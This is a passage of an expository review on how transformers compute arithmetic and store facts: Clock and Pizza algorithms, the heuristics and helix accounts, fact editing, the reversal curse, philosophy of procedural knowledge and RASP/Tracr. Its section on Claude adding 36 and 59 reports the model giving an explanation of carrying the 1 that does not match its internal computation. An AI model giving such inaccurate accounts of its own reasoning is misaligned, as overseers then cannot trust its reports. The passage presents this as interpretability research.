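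The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225°. This is the average of 300° and 150°, so doubling it gives 450°, or 90° after a full turn, which is 3 o'clock again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to find the right pair of slices. The scores for an answer c at one frequency are

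Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the Pizza method's signal when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, the method fails. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, so the method gives the same result for a sum of 8 as for a sum of 10. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

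Researchers can also use this factor to tell the methods apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually turned attention up from fixed to normal, the method changed sharply from Pizza to Clock, with some apparent hybrids in between.

Many networks seemed to use neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy stored the numbers on clean circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract method behind this variety. So even for a task this small, we can learn little about a network's method from its perfect accuracy.

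A network's method can also be simpler than it looks. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because the numbers had been listed in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. The trained networks add exponents in this way, and the exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock. The rule is short, but recognising it requires knowing about discrete logarithms.

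### Many narrow rules in language models

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic from whatever examples appear in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token.

In Llama3-8B, activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. With the rest of the model set to its average activations, this circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance by the study's measure. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough to produce the answer.

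Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Together, these patterns can determine the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Favoring numbers that end in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for a smaller range could then single out 158.

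An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into types like these. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the type, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off the 25 neurons per layer that best fitted a particular prompt, much lower than when they switched off the same number at random. This held at every stage of training they checked.

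Llama3-8B had rules for the arithmetic prompts it got wrong, but the rules were too weak. On average, more neurons matched these prompts than the ones it got right, though together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use no robust algorithm. The result is still useful for rule extraction, because each neuron has a condition, an effect and a rough range, which is most of what a rule needs. But predicting the answer from a list of these neurons requires adding up the effects of many of them, and many don't fire on some inputs that fit their pattern. The list is also much longer than the rule in a school textbook.

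How a model receives numbers may matter a great deal. If 226 arrives as one token, the model has no separate digits to line up. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with one token per digit might work differently. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a transformer for five-digit addition in terms much closer to the textbook method, in which the model adds a pair of digits, decides whether there is a carry, and then uses it. That account started from the human strategy, though, so it is weaker evidence than an account developed without assuming one.

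### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. It studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In all three, a number's activations lie close to a shape called a generalised helix. The shape combines a straight line, which represents the number's size, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps as you count up. The number 36 is at position 0 on the circle of 2 because it is even, position 1 on the circle of 5, position 6 on the circle of 10 and position 36 on the circle of 100. The line needs one coordinate and each circle needs two, which makes nine in total.

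To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. At the best layer, the real activations raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the nine-coordinate helix instead raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

They then traced the calculation through GPT-J:

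1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

This is a version of the Clock with periods that suit decimal numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark have strong evidence for how the model stores numbers and for the order of the stages, but much weaker evidence for the formula used in step 2. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not managed to either.

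### Do the two accounts conflict?

The heuristic and wave accounts of arithmetic conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 repeats its pattern every 10 steps, so it can be described as either a last-digit heuristic or a wave with period 10. A neuron that fires for a range of results can match part of a wave with a much longer period. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves, they kept about 75% of the performance. That is a good fit, but some neurons may not be well described as waves.

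In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that the two descriptions can apply to the same neurons. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. These neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which handles one period, such as 2, 5 or 10, and writes to the circle for that period.

The same 28 neurons also work on months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although its activations for months form a circle of 12 that it could in principle go round instead. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Doing the same with months questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, revealed the correct sum in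 63% of cases, so the error often came in converting the sum back to a month.

Researchers still disagree about whether all this amounts to one algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can learn similar periodic representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in function, so finding circles in a model is not enough to show that it uses the Clock algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical reading of these circuits, describes several interacting processes, whereas the word "mechanism" suggests a single one.

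Using both descriptions seems reasonable. The helix summarizes what most of the neurons approximate. Predicting which sums a model will get wrong probably requires the description of individual neurons, including their gaps and uneven strengths.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They used a second network to separate the model's features, and then mapped which ones influenced which others on this one prompt. Two main paths led to the answer:

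| Path | Features of the inputs | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 36, about 59 | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 + 9 | ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing in this map corresponds to writing down a 5 and carrying a 1. Instead, the estimate determines the tens digit, and it only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

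The middle step is there for the same reason that adding up skip-trigrams failed on the four strings. If a feature just adds a contribution from each digit and becomes active when the total is positive, then a feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums. No feature of this kind can therefore identify a sum directly from the digits. Instead, the model has features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, which work like entries in a memorised addition table.

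Interventions mostly supported the map. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92, so the map is incomplete.

The rule "6 and 9 give 5" applies well beyond written sums. Its table entry is also active in academic citations, where the model has to use a journal's approximate founding date to predict the year of volume 36. Replacing that entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

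### The explanation Claude gave

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers' map for the answer in this conversation contained the same two paths as before.

Claude's explanation is a correct rule for addition and gives 95, but it doesn't describe what happened inside the model, because the map has no 15 and no carried 1. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, while it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Nothing forced the two to agree, so a model can describe a different procedure from the one it uses.

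*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point more generally. A model explains its answer in a separate computation, which already has the answer but may never use the information that led to it. Reading more transcripts can't settle whether it used that information. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make such explanations match the model's internal processing.

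The evidence for the mismatch comes from one sum and from a map that leaves out whatever the second network failed to capture, so the model could be carrying without the map showing it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) makes this somewhat more plausible. It reports that when a model adds several numbers, its activations cluster by the digit it is about to produce, and each cluster splits further by the carry coming in from the right.

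In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether such carries affect a model's answers. He could read them from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but he could not reliably control them. In 64 matched pairs of problems, he swapped the part of the activations that seemed to hold the carry, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. This worked in 12.5% of cases in the final version of the model and 1.6% in an earlier one. A cruder swap of whole activations never worked. These failures could mean that the model doesn't use the carry in this form, or that he intervened in the wrong place.

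### When the model writes out its working

Newer models often write out their steps before they answer. They can then follow the textbook rule, because each digit and carry they have written is available as input for the next prediction.

Dalton compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B on sums with two, four and six digits. The first was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the third also with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Only the third was significantly more accurate with written working than without it, by 6.2 percentage points, but the difference between its gain and the first version's was not statistically significant. Swapping the working between versions gave a clearer result, as all three did better when given the third version's working. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved what the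 model writes more than how it uses it.

He also blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its working. In the third version, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking random statements did. The second version was similarly sensitive, but its accuracy didn't improve as much. Stated carries influence what follows here, unlike those in Claude's explanation after the fact.

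Larger models from 2025 still had trouble with long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did poorly as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9%, 62.9% and 92.4% of their errors respectively: shifting one number out of line with the other, and getting a carry wrong in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The borderline mistakes looked largely independent of one another. If a model gets each such column wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability

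(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 50 borderline columns, that is only about 61%. A method that estimates sizes is more likely to fail on a column that adds up to 10 than on one that adds up to 17, because a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the boundary. A program that follows the textbook rule handles both columns equally well. The pattern of mistakes therefore fits something like the size path in 36 + 59, although the study did not trace the circuits behind the mistakes.

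## Do weights hold statements or procedures?

When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it stated the school rule for carrying, although their map of its features showed a different method. It could use that method but not state it. People also often know how to do things they can't explain, such as speaking grammatically. Philosophers and early AI researchers argued about the difference between knowledge that can be stated and knowledge that can only be used long before transformers existed, and their arguments help in deciding which kind a circuit is.

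### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between knowing that and knowing how in a 1946 paper and his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. Knowing that means knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy, while knowing how means knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant truths and then applying them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, he objected that considering truths can itself be done well or badly. If doing it well required considering further truths first, nobody could ever begin. He added that no list of truths would make a stupid player of a game clever.

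Ryle's opponents, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who can swim knows that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. But an instructor can point at a swimmer and tell a pupil "that is a way you could swim", and the pupil can believe this and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that the swimmer knows the same truth in a practical form. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, models this form on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that a system can carry out. So even philosophers who reject Ryle's conclusion can accept that some knowledge takes the form of a program.

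A medical case suggests that people store knowledge of facts and knowledge of procedures separately. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. However, someone had to remind him of the task at the start of each trial, and critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conclude that his skill drew on both kinds of knowledge.

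The question of how a brain or a machine stores what it knows came from AI, not from Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that bringing mental representations into the dispute begs the question against him. Still, people often treat the two debates as one. For example, Rapaport's *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) lists Ryle's paper first and a chapter by the AI researcher Terry Winograd second.

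### Logic against programs in the 1970s

Winograd's chapter appeared in 1975, when AI researchers disagreed about how to put knowledge into a computer. For example, a declarative system stores the fact that all humans are mortal as a statement, alongside general rules of inference. When it is given the fact that Socrates is human, it infers from the statement that he is mortal. A procedural system instead has a routine that adds "mortal" to the record of every human entered. Both systems record that Socrates is mortal, but only the declarative system can use the same statement to draw other conclusions, such as that an immortal being is not human.

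*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) treats programs and formal logic as opposite extremes. Logical statements are easy to add one at a time because each is valid regardless of what else the system contains. But the system has to search for the relevant ones, and logic systems of the time usually handled fewer than a hundred facts. A program spends no time deciding what to do next, but it can do only what its author planned, and changing one routine may disrupt others that call it.

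Winograd thought that some knowledge, such as how a robot should stack toy blocks, is much easier to write as a program. A blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), quotes his remark that "many things we know are best seen as procedures" to argue against the philosopher Jason Stanley, who reads Winograd as describing two ways of arriving at the same knowledge. The post argues that a system with procedural knowledge need not contain anything that could be true or false. Stanley's reading fits the mortality example, where both systems end up with the same true record, but the post's argument fits the blocks better because the result there is a movement.

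The psychologist John Anderson included both kinds of knowledge in ACT, a theory of the mind he developed from the 1970s onwards. In ACT, a declarative memory holds facts, and a separate memory holds production rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A learner first stores the instructions for a skill as facts, which general-purpose productions look up and follow step by step. With practice, the system builds new productions that perform the skill directly and faster. A theorist writes these productions down as sentences, but the system runs them as procedures and can't inspect them. Anderson used this to explain why experts often struggle to say what they do.

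### Why not everything can be a statement

Could a system hold all its rules as statements? Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, gives a good reason to think not. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
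- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles adds C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, and asks again. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles has more than a thousand lines in his notebook, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

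A computer with only a database would be stuck in the same way. It would also need something that acts on the lines, such as a routine that adds q whenever the database contains both p and "if p, then q". Adding the routine to the database as another line wouldn't help. Ryle used a version of this story to argue that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference.

Carroll's argument requires only one general procedure. Everything else could be statements, and in the logic systems that Winograd described, nearly everything else was. A transformer has such a procedure before training starts, because its matrix multiplications and softmaxes run regardless of what the weights contain. The argument therefore leaves open whether the weights hold statements, further procedures or both.

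### Three ways for a rule to fit

A rule can be true of a system in different ways. Suppose the heating in three houses comes on whenever the temperature falls below 18°C.

- **Stored and consulted:** One house has a controller with the line "heat below 18°C" in a settings file. The control program reads the line, a phone app displays it, and a third program uses it to estimate the bill.
- **Built into a process:** Another house has a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a switch at 18°C. Nothing in it states the rule, but adjusting the strip changes when the heating comes on.
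- **Descriptive only:** In the last house, a resident turns on the heating when she feels cold, which is usually below 18°C. The rule fits the records until she buys a thicker jumper.

We can't tell the houses apart from records of their temperatures and heating. Behaviour can also mislead us about programs. Winograd explains that ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, replied "Tell me more about your family" to any phrase containing the word "mother". An observer could easily credit it with knowing that mothers are relatives, but that statement only described ELIZA's behaviour and played no part in producing it.

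Interventions can distinguish a rule built into a model from one that only describes its behavior. Language models mostly make English verbs agree with their subjects, but the agreement rule might only describe their output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews experiments that test this. In one, researchers erased information about singular and plural from the activations of the model BERT, and the more they erased, the worse its verb agreement got. In another, they altered BERT's representation of which words were inside a relative clause, and its choice of verb changed as English grammar would predict. BERT evidently uses both pieces of information, but these experiments don't show that it contains the sentence "verbs agree with their subjects".

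### Where the induction head belongs

The rule that an induction head follows is built into a process.

The induction rule describes the model's internal process as well as its output, because changes to the model have the effects that the rule's mechanism predicts. For example, an induction head needs each token to carry information about the one before it. When Olsson and colleagues built that information into the attention keys of one-layer models, the models developed in-context learning.

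In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, the induction head's weights make it predict that what followed a token before will follow it again, but no vector represents that rule. Later components receive the head's output, which favours a particular token. They have no access to the weights that produced it, so they can't produce a statement of the rule or apply it to a different problem.

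The distinction between statements and procedures is useful only when it concerns what one part of a system can do with the contents of another. The phone app can read the line about 18°C, whereas no attention head can read another head's matrices. A computer does read the weights from memory, just as the controller reads its settings file, but in that sense every program on an ordinary computer is stored data, and the distinction disappears.

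The head does consult the prompt. After "Dursley" has appeared, the activations contain the information that "ley" followed "urs", and the head looks this up. It is therefore much like one of Anderson's productions, a fixed procedure that works on changing data. The activations can hold more than pairs of tokens. In the ABA task, they hold something like "the first item again", which is closer to a rule that is stored and consulted. But this is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, and it lasts only as long as the prompt.

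Intellectualists could accept all of this and still say the model knows a truth in a practical form. However we define knowledge, the placing depends on how the network's parts are connected.

### What the steps explain and what they leave out

An explanation of this kind gives the steps in order and identifies which component causes each change. It also predicts the results of new experiments. For example, removing the tag at one position should stop the head from attending there. A statement such as "the model expects names to recur" makes no such prediction because it doesn't identify any components.

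Copying works because texts repeat themselves, so the steps alone don't explain why it is a good idea. D'Angelo and colleagues supplied part of the missing explanation by showing that soft matching closely resembles a sensible method of estimating probabilities from little data. Tracing connections could not have produced their argument, which was about the statistical problem.

The steps also don't show what the model represents as true. If a prompt quotes someone as saying "the Earth is flat" and later repeats "the Earth is", an induction head will make "flat" more likely whether the text endorses, mocks or refutes the claim. The higher probability is a prediction about words, and nothing in the circuit makes it a belief about the Earth.

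According to Millière, a pattern of activations represents something when it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the pattern can misrepresent the thing. The induction head carries and uses information about which token came before. It can also misrepresent this, since similar tokens partly match each other. So the circuit represents something about the text, which is much less than a view about the world.

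The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for keeping both algorithmic explanations and explanations in terms of goals and beliefs. He accepts that an algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better, but thinks that goals and beliefs can explain why it acted and can capture generalisations that the algorithm obscures. Goals and beliefs add very little to an explanation of an induction head, but they could add much more for a model that is planning a move in chess.

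### Facts as entries in a memory

If the weights hold any statements, the best candidates are facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The main early work on how models recall such facts dates from 2021 to 2023.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) proposed that an MLP works like a memory. Each row of its first matrix, W₁, is a key that responds to certain patterns in the text. The corresponding column of the second matrix, W₂, is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely.

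In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues searched a model for individual facts. They gave it a prompt about a landmark, added noise to the landmark's name so that the model no longer gave the right city, and then restored activations from the run without noise, a few at a time. Restoring activations near the end of the prompt brought back the right answer, as expected, but so did restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the landmark's name.

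They then tried to change the fact. Let k\* be the list of neuron activations in one of these MLPs when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", so that W₂k\* is the MLP's output. Let v\* be an output that would make the model answer "Rome". In simplified form, their edit is

W₂′ = W₂ + (v\* − W₂k\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other list of activations k, the output changes by

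(v\* − W₂k\*) × (k\*ᵀk) / (k\*ᵀk\*)

The fraction measures how much k resembles k\*. If it is 0.9 for another sentence about the Eiffel Tower, that sentence gets 90% of the change. If it is 0.01 for a sentence about Rome, almost nothing happens. (The full method also takes account of which activations are common in ordinary text, so as to disturb other facts less.)

The edited model gave "Rome" in differently worded sentences, and Chalmers notes that it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is some evidence for a stored statement, because several kinds of output changed together. But he also reports that the edit seems to work in only one direction, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. This may be because, under the formula, the edit takes effect only when the activations resemble those for "Eiffel Tower". The edit also seemed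 to depend on particular words, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled separately.

Later work made it harder to say where a fact is stored. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes recall in three steps. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject at the last token of its name, information about the question reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads there pick out the requested attribute. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the layers where tracing located a fact poorly predicted which layers were best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not necessarily show where the original fact was stored.

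These facts resemble entries in a phone book sorted by name. A person can easily look up a number by name, and can also find the name for a number by reading every page. A transformer can't read through its own weights, so it has to start from the name. A faithful rule for the Eiffel Tower should therefore run from the tower to the city: if the text contains the tower's name and a question about its location, "Paris" becomes more probable.

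### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested whether models that learn a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. They fine-tuned existing models on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could complete the statement when given the name, but couldn't say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Anyone who holds "A is B" as a statement should be able to do both tasks, because both rely on the same fact.

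The pattern also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the training text probably contains these facts much more often in one direction. The experiment with invented people avoids that problem.

When "A is B" was in the prompt, however, models could easily answer the reverse question. Attention can retrieve either name from the other because both are present in the activations. A fact can therefore be usable in more ways when it is in the prompt than when it is stored only in the weights.

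In 2024, Zhu and colleagues explained the difference theoretically. They showed that in simplified models, training on "A B" strengthens the weights that lead from A to B without necessarily strengthening those from B to A. The bigram table of a zero-layer transformer is a simple example. It has separate entries for B after A and A after B, and training on text with only one order raises only one of them.

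Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva and colleagues in 2024, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. In 2025, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a large transformer, to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, and it did better than GPT-4o at giving the previous line of a poem. The curse therefore comes largely from learning to predict text from left to right and is avoidable in transformers.

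*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, from 2024, found that models that had learned a fact with the name first could often answer the reversed question if it was multiple choice. This makes sense if recall runs only forwards, because a model given the candidates can start from each name and check which one leads to the description. Models that write out their reasoning can do something similar by listing candidates first.

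The reversal curse is good evidence that the weights of these models don't hold complete, freely usable statements. It doesn't show that they contain no declarative knowledge, since people also recall some things in one direction only. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, but we still say they know which letter comes before Q. However, people can usually work out the answer by reciting to themselves, which a model that has to answer immediately can't do.

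### Facts and methods in the training text

Facts and procedures also seem to come from different parts of the training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues studied this in two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. For each question, they used influence functions to estimate how much each document had influenced the model's answer. Influence functions approximate the effect of giving a document more or less weight in training, without retraining the model.

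For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to be influential across many problems of one type. They often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code, and the most influential documents rarely contained the answer.

This fits the idea that a model learns facts one by one and methods in a more general form, but it is weaker evidence about how the weights hold them. A page that explains how to find the slope of a line states the method in words, so it is declarative text that helps produce a skill. The researchers' method is also approximate, and they sampled only a small part of the training data, so some answers may have been in documents they didn't examine.

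### Reading out what a model believes

Even if the weights contain no sentences, researchers may be able to describe a model in terms of beliefs and goals. Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. A list of active features is not enough to identify these attitudes. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing a goal of killing humans or an instruction not to kill them.

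He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system would record another's attitudes over time. The log of a model playing chess might list the goal of winning, an 80% credence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects a neural network's active judgments to be in its activations and its standing beliefs to be in its weights.

Existing methods can do only parts of this. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used, handles one chosen fact at a time. Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, need examples where researchers already know what is true. Sparse autoencoders find many features without such examples, but don't show how the features combine into a proposition. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but they may not match what happens inside the model.

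In one of the more promising results, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to recognise names, another to recognise countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Given a prompt containing the statement that Greg lives in Italy, for instance, the probes together could recover that proposition from the model's activations. Doing the same for everything a model has learned in training is a much bigger task, because most of it is inactive at any given time.

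Chalmers considers the objection that a complete log would be infinite, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only active or important attitudes. Another objection is that models change their answers when the wording changes. He replies that they may have no stable belief in such cases, just as people sometimes half believe things. The reversal curse would be one such case. A log entry saying "A is B" would be misleading without a note about which questions elicit it.

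Another objection is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by proposing a broader category of attitudes that don't require a mind, and says that even a thermostat plausibly has representations and goals in this sense. This makes the project easier to defend, but it makes each log entry less informative about the mechanism. The metal strip that closes a switch at 18°C would qualify as readily as the controller that reads a settings file. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. A successful log would therefore describe a model usefully in sentences, but the model's weights could still be procedural throughout.

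### Circuits as a sign of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat circuits as more than procedures. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if one feature unites many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding if it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

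Beckmann and Queloz's account helps explain grokking, in which a network replaces memorised answers with a general method. They point out that networks usually become simpler during this change, which is hard to explain if networks only collect statistics about their training data.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that to count as a representation, a feature must do more than correlate with something in the world. It must also help to cause the relevant behaviour and explain its success. This is their answer to the sceptic's objection that any system that predicts well must contain something that correlates with the causes of its data. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model steered every conversation to the bridge and said that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but it is less clear that it shows understanding,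 because the intervention made the model talk nonsense.

The highest level of understanding is harder to attribute to a circuit. A pocket calculator has a compact circuit that covers more sums than anyone could memorise, but few people would say it understands addition. The transformer learned its method while the calculator's was built in, but that is a difference in the circuits' origins. If understanding also requires being able to explain a principle, or to notice when it doesn't apply, a circuit that only produces answers does not understand. Beckmann and Queloz more cautiously describe an organisation that can support "understanding-like unification", and they stress that models use such circuits alongside cruder shortcuts.

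An induction head is hard to place on this scale. It is compact and general, like a circuit at the top level. But it tracks only which token followed which, much like the simple word statistics that Beckmann and Queloz place below all three levels. Compactness and generality can be measured, at least roughly, but how much they count towards understanding depends on what the circuit tracks.

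## Can a trained transformer be turned into a program automatically?

Researchers worked out induction heads and the circuits for modular addition largely by hand, and they have to repeat that work for every new network. A tool that converted a network's weights into a program would save much of this effort. Researchers built such tools for older kinds of neural network decades ago.

### Rules from older networks

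In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of methods for extracting rules from trained networks. Some methods translated individual units into if-then rules. Others treated the network as a black box and fitted rules to its outputs.

Recurrent networks suit this kind of work. They read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector, the hidden state, with each token. If a network has learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s, its hidden states might fall into two clusters, one for "even" and one for "odd". A 0 would keep the network in the same cluster, and a 1 would move it to the other. The clusters and the moves between them form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table of moves between them. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles published a way to extract automata from recurrent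 networks in 1996.

A transformer computes layer by layer, and each position can draw on many others at once. No single state passes from token to token. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, observed that recurrent networks have a direct parallel in finite automata but transformers had no familiar parallel. They proposed a small programming language, RASP, as one.

### Writing a program for a transformer

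A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Element-wise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program uses a pair of operations that together do the job of an attention head:

- **Select** compares every pair of positions and marks which positions each one should look at.
- **Aggregate** averages a variable over the positions that select has marked.

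For example, a short program can compute, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Each position then selects itself and all earlier positions, and the aggregate operation averages their marks.

| Position | Token | Mark | Selected positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
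| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, and `select` compares only two positions at a time. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then makes an MLP for each element-wise operation and an attention head for each select-aggregate pair, assigns them to layers, and fills in the matrices. For the program above, the compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. No two variables share a dimension.

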